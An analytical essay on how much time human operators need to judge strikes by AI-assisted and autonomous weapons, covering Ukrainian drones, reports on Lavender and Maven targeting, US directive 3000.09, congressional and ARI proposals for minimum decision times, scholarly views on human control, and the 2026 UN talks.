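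Ukraine is also short of operators. A second opinion piece in The Cipher Brief reports that one brigade lost up to 70 percent of its drone operators in a week, and that front-line units have only 50 to 60 percent of their authorised strength. Officials first want operators to be able to control drones from anywhere in the country, and eventually want full autonomy. Moving operators away from the front would protect them and keep human judgement in targeting, but the drones would depend even more on the communication link.

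Each operator could also handle more drones. With a Ukrainian system called Pasika, one pilot can launch dozens of drones and send them to hover at a waiting point. Pilots then take control of individual drones and attack manually. This shortens the interval between attacks without letting software choose the targets. It also puts the drones near the enemy before anyone has found a target, which removes most of the 20-minute flight.

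The number of possible targets creates a separate problem. The same opinion piece says that Avengers, a Ukrainian system that analyses drone and camera footage, can flag up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, or about one every 50 seconds. People still check the targets and decide where to use scarce ammunition.

If each check took five minutes, 12,000 of them would take 1,000 hours, or a full working week for 25 people. If the army assigned only five people, they would have one minute per target. The article raises the concern that exhausted staff will approve whatever the software recommends, which seems likely with five people. But the army's own staffing decision would have caused the one-minute limit.

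### AI-assisted target lists in Gaza and Iran

This kind of limit matters most in the reports about Gaza. Anonymous intelligence officers told the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine that early in the war, staff often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system that marked people as suspected Hamas members, despite evidence that up to 10 percent of its choices were wrong. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) summarises these claims. One officer said they spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man.

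The Israeli military disputed the account, saying that it did not use AI to identify militants, that the system was a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Both sides could be partly right, since an army can require an independent check while its officers complete one in 20 seconds. The testimony is better evidence of what some officers did than the official statement, which is more useful as evidence of what they were supposed to do.

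Twenty seconds may be enough to take in a traffic scene, but checking whether someone belongs to an armed group means comparing records from different sources. A glance to confirm that the target is male hardly tests membership. An officer who spent 20 seconds on each target would approve 180 in an hour. If 10 percent were wrong and the check caught none of them, 18 of those approvals would be mistakes.

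Officers can check the identity of a person on a list days before a strike, though they may have to act quickly once they locate someone who is about to leave. The urgency of the strike therefore does not easily explain the 20-second pace that the officer described. That pace fits better with a demand for many approvals from few people.

Keating cites a Bloomberg report that US forces used Maven, a command-and-control system made by Palantir, to help strike 1,000 targets on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran. Spread over 24 hours, that is one target every 86 seconds, which makes careful human review seem impossible.

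But people can review targets in parallel and before the war starts. Fifty officers who divided the 1,000 targets among themselves could spend two hours on each and finish in a 40-hour week. If five officers had to approve the same list in a single 10-hour day, they would have three minutes per target. Keating gives no review time for the list or for a single target, so these figures only illustrate how much the time per target depends on preparation.

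A strike on the first day hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, mostly children. Keating attributes it to outdated data that someone had probably fed into the system. It is unclear how much Maven contributed. An officer who spent longer on the same old data might still have approved the strike, but a recent photograph might have prevented it. Palantir later changed the software so that it reviews the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation.

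### The swarm simulations

The best-known evidence that requiring human approval loses battles comes from SESU, a programme run by the US Army and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It simulated a company of 200 to 300 soldiers with large numbers of drones and ground robots. Real soldiers commanded the simulated robots, which could organise themselves, recognise threats and attack.

An expert on the programme described the results at an Army conference in October 2020, which reporters could attend only if they did not name the participants. This was the expert mentioned earlier, who complained that people kept interrupting the machines and warned that the delay would mean losing. According to the original report in Breaking Defense, the expert called sending a picture, letting a person look at it and waiting for them to press a button "an eternity at machine speed".

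Smithsonian Magazine later reported that the interruptions had made units lose to companies with less human involvement. The original article only quotes a warning about losing, and gives no win rates, number of battles or length of delay. Neither article points to published data, so outsiders can't tell how large the effect was or whether it appeared in most of the simulated battles.

According to Breaking Defense, AI could not yet do these tasks in the real world but could in the "radically simplified environment" of a simulation. If the robots in a simulation always recognise the enemy correctly, a person's check can never prevent a mistake and can only waste time. A fair test would include civilians, friendly troops and decoys, and would penalise a unit for shooting them. Neither article mentions such penalties.

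The experts also made two arguments that do not depend on reaction speed. First, a robot that needs permission has to send a clear picture or video, which takes a strong connection, and it is useless if jamming cuts it off. Second, soldiers who direct every move may prevent the software from using tactics that people would not think of. Both are good reasons to stop micromanaging a robot's route or formation, but neither requires the robot to decide which people to kill.

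### Does the slower side lose?

The Cipher Brief piece on machine speed, introduced in the first section, makes the strongest form of the competitive argument. It argues that one side may prefer to keep a person in the loop, but its enemy may not. If the enemy removes that person, its cycle runs orders of magnitude faster, and the first side's review step, which protects against mistakes, becomes a disadvantage in battle.

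A reviewer can check one thing that the machine tends to miss, such as the age of the intelligence, without redoing the rest of its work. The piece also presents too stark a choice when it says that a reviewer must either repeat all the machine's work, which leaves little point in using the machine, or add little.

The argument for speed is strongest when two armed machines meet. Suppose two drones see each other at the same moment and each shot has a 70 percent chance of destroying the other drone. If one fires immediately and the other waits five seconds for approval, the one that waits has a 70 percent chance of being destroyed before it can shoot. A five-second wait makes almost no difference to a drone that has just flown for 20 minutes to reach a parked truck.

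Even in the duel, a commander can give authorisation in advance, and a person attacking a truck can choose it and let the machine steer. In both cases, the weapon moves at machine speed after a human decision. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told New Scientist that partial human oversight would "evaporate almost immediately under the pressure of war", according to Smithsonian Magazine. The Zaporizhzhia drone gives his worry some support, although Ukrainian forces have mostly left the choice of target to people through several years of desperate fighting.

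A fast attack is also of little use if it hits the wrong target. In an Afghan firefight Ramos describes, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to the enemy. He gave permission to fire, his platoon engaged the wrong location, and two American soldiers were wounded. A person made that mistake, so it doesn't prove that people judge better than machines. Ramos thinks software might have helped by flagging contradictions in what he was hearing. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but he wants people to keep the decision in close combat, where a child crouching by a road could be playing or planting a bomb.

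Speed can also turn a mistake into a war. Suppose two rival navies set their patrol drones to return fire within one second, and a faulty sensor causes one drone to shoot. The navies could exchange several volleys before an officer on either side understood the first. Lewis's *Flash War* describes a hypothetical accidental war of this kind.

Delay has already prevented some mistakes from spreading. Keating recalls Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a computer's warning of an American missile launch to be false and did not pass it on. He also describes a CNN report from September 2026 that US forces had prepared to board a Chinese ship because an analyst using AI had wrongly reported nuclear components on board. Military aircraft were already in the air when someone discovered the error, and one of CNN's sources thought it "almost started a war". It is not known how the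 error was found, but organising the boarding took long enough to leave time to call it off.

Two rivals might both be safer if they kept such delays. But neither can easily inspect the other's software, so each may fear that the other has removed its delays and remove its own.

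## What do the rules require, and could they set a minimum decision time?

The main US policy on autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), sets no minimum time for a person to decide whether to fire. It requires human judgment but lets the Pentagon decide for each weapon how much is enough. Directive 3000.09 replaced a 2012 version and covers weapons with some autonomy from design through use, but not cyber weapons, mines or munitions that an operator guides by hand.

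### Judgment, review and the exemption for fast defence

The directive requires designers to build weapons that let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The word "appropriate" gives the Pentagon a lot of discretion. An operator who approves every shot could satisfy the requirement, and so could a commander who spends an hour setting limits for a Patriot battery and then lets it fire automatically.

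The directive therefore does not require a human in the loop. But in June 2026 a Defense Department official told reporters that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. This can be true only if "in the loop" means that a person switches the weapon on, because the directive contains a procedure for approving weapons that select and engage targets by themselves. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the definitions need an update because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

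One of the directive's more specific requirements is that a weapon must complete its engagements within the period and area the commander intended, or else stop or request further input from the operator. This is the closest the directive comes to a time limit, but it restricts how long the weapon may keep engaging targets and doesn't give the operator a minimum time to decide.

The controls must also make clear to trained operators which actions they have to take and which the weapon will take by itself. In 2003, a Patriot battery fired a missile at a US Navy jet after the tactical director ordered the launchers to "ready". A console that met this standard would have warned the director that the order would fire a missile.

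Autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The first approval comes from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Emil Michael, who made the 90-second argument about hypersonic missiles, is one of the three. For the second approval, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes his place. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, targets or operating environment requires a new review.

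The main exemption from this senior review covers operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend an occupied base, or a vehicle or ship with people aboard, against "time-critical or saturation attacks". These weapons may select only "materiel" targets (equipment, not people). The table shows how a plain reading of the directive applies to a few new weapons.

| Weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
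|---|---|---|
| Supervised gun on a crewed ship that shoots down missiles | No | It defends a platform with people aboard |
| Supervised laser that protects an occupied base from a drone swarm | No | It defends an installation against a saturation attack |
| Supervised gun that selects and shoots people approaching the same base | Yes | People are not materiel |
| Drone that searches an area and picks out an enemy tank | Yes | It attacks instead of defending |
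| Drone that can hit only the tank an operator has selected | No | It is semi-autonomous |

An exempt weapon still needs testing, a legal review and a design that allows for human judgment. The Pentagon must also document why the weapon qualifies for the exemption, first before development and again before it enters service. The exemption makes very fast defences easier to approve, but it does not cover weapons that nobody supervises.

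The directive does not define "time-critical" in seconds or state how much time a supervisor needs to stop a mistaken shot. An aircraft seems to count as materiel even with a pilot inside. If it does, the exemption covers weapons that could repeat the Patriot accidents, as long as their purpose is local defence.

### The order to revise the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump issued a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. A week after the order, Senator Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected to it in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. According to his letter, the memorandum's aims include "eliminat[ing] unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and adapting commercial or open-source AI (Gallego, 2026).

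Gallego warned that weaker safeguards and hurried reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also worried that if an autonomous weapon killed civilians in an allied country, that country's government might close its bases or airspace to US forces. That possibility would give an adversary a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an accident.

He asked whether the Pentagon had assessed this danger, whether it briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory, and what staff it had assigned to limiting civilian harm. He did not ask for a minimum decision time. He wanted answers by 26 June. He had not received a reply when he spoke to NOTUS the week after sending the letter.

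Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 version, was less worried. He told NOTUS that his team had written it to adapt to new technology, and he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. Like other armed forces, the US Army had a strong interest in reliable weapons in 2003, but it went to war with a Patriot system that it knew sometimes misclassified tracks.

The Pentagon does not seem to have published a revised directive by late November 2026, almost three months after the deadline. It may have missed the deadline or finished a revision without releasing it, so it is unclear whether the 2023 text still describes current policy in full.

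Meanwhile, the Pentagon has gone ahead with autonomous weapons. On 30 September Hegseth ordered a plan for a new military command for autonomous warfare, to be ready by October 2027. The next day the acting Army secretary told the Army to speed up several projects, including "autonomous fires", so that they are in use by fiscal 2028, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

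### Congress and the defence bill

Congress could write the directive's main requirement into law, which would stop a president or defence secretary from removing it by memorandum. NOTUS reports that the Senate's version of the fiscal 2027 defence bill would forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". The bill would also forbid using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon.

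The bill does not explain what that judgment would involve. A court or inspector would face the same difficulty as a reader of the directive, because an officer who studied a target for two hours and one who glanced at it for two seconds could both claim to have used an appropriate level of judgment.

Another provision would require the Pentagon to report to Congress on incidents involving autonomous weapons. This could be more useful for learning about decision time, especially if "incident" includes mistakes that an operator stopped. If the term covers only accidents, Congress will still not know how often operators stop mistakes.

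Members of both parties support some kind of limit but also worry about falling behind adversaries. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, told NOTUS that any policy might be out of date in six months and that the United States must be able to respond to whatever its adversaries introduce. The bill had not reached the Senate floor in June, and its final contents were still uncertain in October. The Senate version would also create a command for robotic and autonomous systems, according to National Law Review.

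### What the law of war requires

The directive requires everyone who authorises or operates these weapons to follow the law of war, which applies whether or not a computer is involved. According to the summary in Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the parties to a conflict must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them.

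The most detailed version of these duties is in Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. People who plan or decide on an attack must:

- do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one
- choose weapons and methods that avoid or minimise harm to civilians
- refrain from attacking if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage

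An attacker must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts that its forces must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take feasible precautions.

These duties don't specify a number of seconds either, but what they require depends on the time available. Governments generally take "feasible" to mean what is practically possible in the circumstances. A ship's crew with 12 seconds before a missile arrives can check the missile's speed, course and height, and the law does not require research that would take an hour. A staff officer choosing a building to bomb next week has time to do far more, so the law requires more.

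Haste is hard to excuse when an attacker could have waited. One officer described 20-second checks of names on the Lavender list. If that account is accurate, and the army could have checked those names days earlier, a longer check was feasible. A shortage of staff would be a weak defence if the army had set the pace itself.

The duties apply to people who plan attacks as well as to the person at the console. A commander who authorises a weapon to attack vehicles for an hour has to consider which vehicles are likely to pass during that hour. This is difficult because, as Anews points out, the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where.

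The duty to call off an attack is harder to apply to a weapon that nobody can contact, such as a drone that has lost its link and steers itself for the last minute of its flight. The law doesn't clearly forbid such a weapon, since soldiers can't recall an artillery shell either, but the planner has to account for that minute before launch.

### The five-second proposal

In April 2026 the advocacy group ARI proposed that Congress require that a person have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Under the proposal, called "Human in the Loop Delay Minima", commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, provided they notified Congress, much as the government already does for some cyber operations and covert actions. Defensive weapons that could not work with any delay would be exempt.

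ARI wants to make semi-autonomous weapons the default, so that anyone who wanted less human control would have to apply for a waiver or qualify for an exemption. At present, someone who wants more human control often has to justify the delay. Reversing that burden may be the proposal's most valuable feature, and it would work much the same way whether the minimum decision time were four seconds or eight.

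The group's case for a fixed minimum also depends on the kind of software now entering weapons. Older systems such as Aegis follow rules that engineers wrote, so engineers can trace a mistake. A machine-learning system learns its rules from examples and can report high confidence in a wrong answer when conditions change. Maven's image-recognition software, trained on images of Afghanistan, was of little use in Ukraine until its developers added satellite images from there. An enemy can also cause errors by corrupting the training data or altering how an object looks. Researchers have made an image-recognition system mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign with a few pieces of tape.

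A person might notice that kind of mistake at once, so even a short pause could help. But five seconds is too short to discover that someone tampered with the training data a year earlier. ARI therefore pairs the delay with a certificate that a manufacturer would need before winning a contract. The certificate would list the data behind the software, the conditions in which it works, its known failures and the uses it is unsuitable for.

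### Where the thresholds come from

ARI defends five seconds by citing thresholds of 3, 7 and 10 seconds. It gives no separate source for the 3- and 7-second thresholds, but the sentence before them cites the driving experiment by Lu, Coster and de Winter and the Canadian report by Bryant and Smith on telling friend from foe. It cites Hawley's study of Patriot for the 10-second threshold.

| ARI's claim | Support in the cited work |
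|---|---|
| In less than about 3 seconds, people cannot build even minimal awareness | Weak. Drivers could place cars across the road's width after 3 seconds, which shows what they had learned by then and not the least time they needed |
| Understanding improves until about 7 seconds, and more time then adds little | Partial. This fits the number of cars drivers remembered, but they located cars better until 12 seconds and judged speeds better until 20 |
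| With 10 seconds or less, as in the 2003 Patriot accidents, it makes no real difference whether the weapon is in manual or automatic mode | Doubtful. The British summary gives the crew that shot down the Tornado about a minute to decide |

ARI does not explain which of Bryant and Smith's results supports a particular number of seconds. None of the three thresholds comes from an experiment that varied how long people had to decide whether to fire a weapon.

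The thresholds are also hard to reconcile. If people can't understand and override a machine's recommendation in ten seconds, they can't do it in five, so the proposed minimum would be pointless. ARI might reply that the ten seconds run from detection to impact and include the interceptor's flight, which leaves less than ten for the decision. It would then need to estimate how much time remains for the decision.

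Five seconds remains a defensible guess for a simple check by someone who is already following the contact. ARI calls the figure deliberately conservative and places it at the bottom of the range in which judgment is possible. It is much harder to defend for someone who has just looked up and must judge an unfamiliar scene.

### Would a delay produce judgment?

A law can set a minimum decision time, but it can't ensure that the operator uses that time to think. ARI accepts this and calls time "a necessary but insufficient condition", because operators also need training, an informative display and commanders who want them to question the machine.

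The accidents support that concession. The crews involved in the Iran Air, Tornado and Ukraine International Airlines shootdowns had between ten seconds and seven minutes, so a five-second minimum would have made no difference. The reported 20-second checks in Gaza would also have met it.

A pause might have prevented the launch against the F/A-18. If the Patriot battery had shown a five-second countdown after the order to "ready", the tactical director could have seen that a launch was coming and cancelled it. Delays are better at catching unintended actions than at improving bad judgments. But a Patriot battery would probably qualify for the exemption.

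The wording would also matter, because the law could either make the weapon wait for the operator's approval or let it fire after five seconds unless the operator objects. ARI calls the default semi-autonomous, which suggests approval, but also describes the window as a chance to intervene, which sounds more like a veto.

Congress would also have to decide when the clock starts and whether each target gets its own five-second window. With a communication delay of 1.5 seconds, a remote operator might have only 3.5 seconds to look at the target. If 100 targets could share one window, the operator would have a twentieth of a second for each, about a sixth of a simple reaction time. Giving each target its own window would solve this but limit one operator to 12 targets a minute.

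A rule based on performance could avoid some of these problems. Before a weapon entered service, testers could mix deliberate errors into its recommendations and count how many of them operators caught. If operators caught 19 out of 20 errors when they had 12 seconds but only 8 out of 20 when they had 5, the minimum for that weapon and task could be 12 seconds. These tests would fit well within the realistic testing the directive already requires. This approach would take more work than setting a single minimum for all weapons, and the armed forces would be evaluating themselves unless outsiders took part.

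### Would rivals wait?

Rivals may not adopt a delay that Congress imposes on American weapons. That difference could decide a duel between two drones, but it hardly matters in an attack on a parked vehicle. A rule that covered only attacks on targets that stay put would put American forces at very little disadvantage, even if no other country adopted it.

An international minimum would be harder to enforce, because the delay would be set in software. A government could show inspectors a weapon that waited five seconds and shorten the delay the next day. Recordings from the weapon could reveal the change later, but few countries would hand them over during a war.

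The rule's own waivers could also weaken it. A commander who expects a heavy attack will want one, and if commanders routinely received them in wartime, the rule would apply mainly to exercises. ARI does not specify whether Congress would learn of a waiver before or after the engagement.

### How much control is enough?

People who agree on how quickly an operator can think may still disagree about whether someone has to think about each target. Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist who campaigns against autonomous weapons, believes someone has to. In *Staying in the Loop* (2016), he ranks five levels of human control.

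| Level | Who does what | Sharkey's view |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | The ideal |
| 2 | The computer suggests targets and a person chooses among them | Acceptable if the person has the time and information to deliberate |
| 3 | The computer selects a target and a person must approve it | Too vulnerable to automation bias |
| 4 | The computer selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto it | Unacceptable |
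| 5 | The computer selects and attacks without a person | Unacceptable |

By this standard, a five-second rule would be far too weak. It would put a weapon at level 3 if a person had to approve the attack, or level 4 if the person could only veto it. Sharkey wants the person to understand the situation around the target at the time of the attack, to have enough time to consider whether the attack is necessary and whom else it might hurt, and to be able to stop it quickly.

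That standard is reasonable for planned strikes, where a person can usually take hours to decide, but very difficult to meet against a sea-skimming missile. Applied strictly, it would rule out the automatic modes of Phalanx and Patriot, and crews would sometimes die as a result.

The Australian researcher Kate Devitt considers engagements that are too fast for anyone to follow. In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023) she proposes "advance control directives", modelled on the documents in which patients state what treatment they want if they can no longer decide. Commanders would deliberate beforehand, record what an autonomous weapon may do in a future situation, and be responsible for the result. On this view, they exercise control through the directive, so the speed of the engagement matters much less.

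This resembles the doctrine that crews already enter into Aegis, with more emphasis on recording who decided what and why. It also has the familiar weakness that commanders can't foresee every aircraft, just as patients can't foresee every illness. The medical comparison is also imperfect because commanders, unlike patients, make decisions about other people's bodies.

The disagreement between Sharkey and Devitt is largely about how well a commander can predict what the weapon will meet. On the open ocean, where almost nothing but a missile flies low and fast towards a ship, deciding in advance about all such objects is nearly as good as deciding about each one. In a town, "any armed man in this street" could be an enemy soldier, a policeman or a shopkeeper, so a commander who decides about them all in advance has not really judged any of them.

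Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law, questions the assumption behind both positions that a human decision is the better standard. In *The Concept of 'the Human' in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), he argues that critics compare machines with an idealised soldier who sees the world accurately, controls their emotions and reasons well. In psychological research, people fall well short of this ideal, especially when tired and frightened. On this view, giving a person more time to decide is valuable only if that person would decide better than the machine.

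The *Vincennes* case supports Heller's argument, because the computer showed the airliner climbing while several people believed it was descending. But human error doesn't show that machines are reliable, and the two Patriot shootdowns began with a machine's error.

Machines running the same software can also all fail at once. Suppose 100 crews each have a 4 percent chance of firing at the wrong target, independently of one another. On average, four will do so. Now suppose identical software runs 100 weapons and has a 2 percent chance of containing a flaw that makes all of them fire at the wrong target. The average falls to two mistakes, but if the flaw is present, there are 100 at once. Someone worried about starting a war might therefore prefer the crews, even though they make more mistakes on average.

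Comparing real crews and real weapons on the same targets could in principle settle Heller's challenge, but most of the necessary records of stopped and mistaken shots are missing or secret. Part of Sharkey's position would hold even if the results went against it, because many people who oppose these weapons also think it is wrong in itself for a machine to choose which person to kill.

### The UN talks

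Governments have discussed these questions for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to draft elements of an agreement by consensus, without deciding whether it would be binding (UN, 2025). The group met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026, according to a UN transcript.

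During the drafting, at a meeting before the formal sessions of 2026, one delegation wanted to prohibit any system that does not allow "meaningful human control" or context-appropriate human judgement and control, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. As with the American directive, governments could agree to either phrase in principle and still disagree about whether a two-second veto would satisfy it.

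In September, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons (Geo News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, then proposed that the convention's review conference in November launch negotiations on rules.

The conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November without that decision. Countries gave themselves two more years to "elaborate" a possible accord (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). The conference's president explained that some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the mandate (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). The expert group will develop the text and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*,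 2026).

Most participants wanted a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons. Halfway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in support, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding measures, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). Because the convention works by consensus, a few opponents can block a large majority, and these three include some of the countries whose weapons a treaty would most need to cover.

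The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, regretted a missed opportunity. It pointed out that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a call the month before to negotiate an instrument, according to Anews.

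Reports of the September text and the November mandate mention no minimum decision time. The ICRC argued for a new protocol in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, but it does not ask for a minimum decision time either. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest. Its earlier recommendations, from 2021, include limits on the types of target, the area and duration of an attack, and the situations in which forces may use such weapons.

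These limits would still allow most of the defences that have to fire within seconds, because those defences shoot at missiles, shells and drones. They would most restrict weapons that search for people to attack, where the attacker can usually take longer than five seconds to decide.
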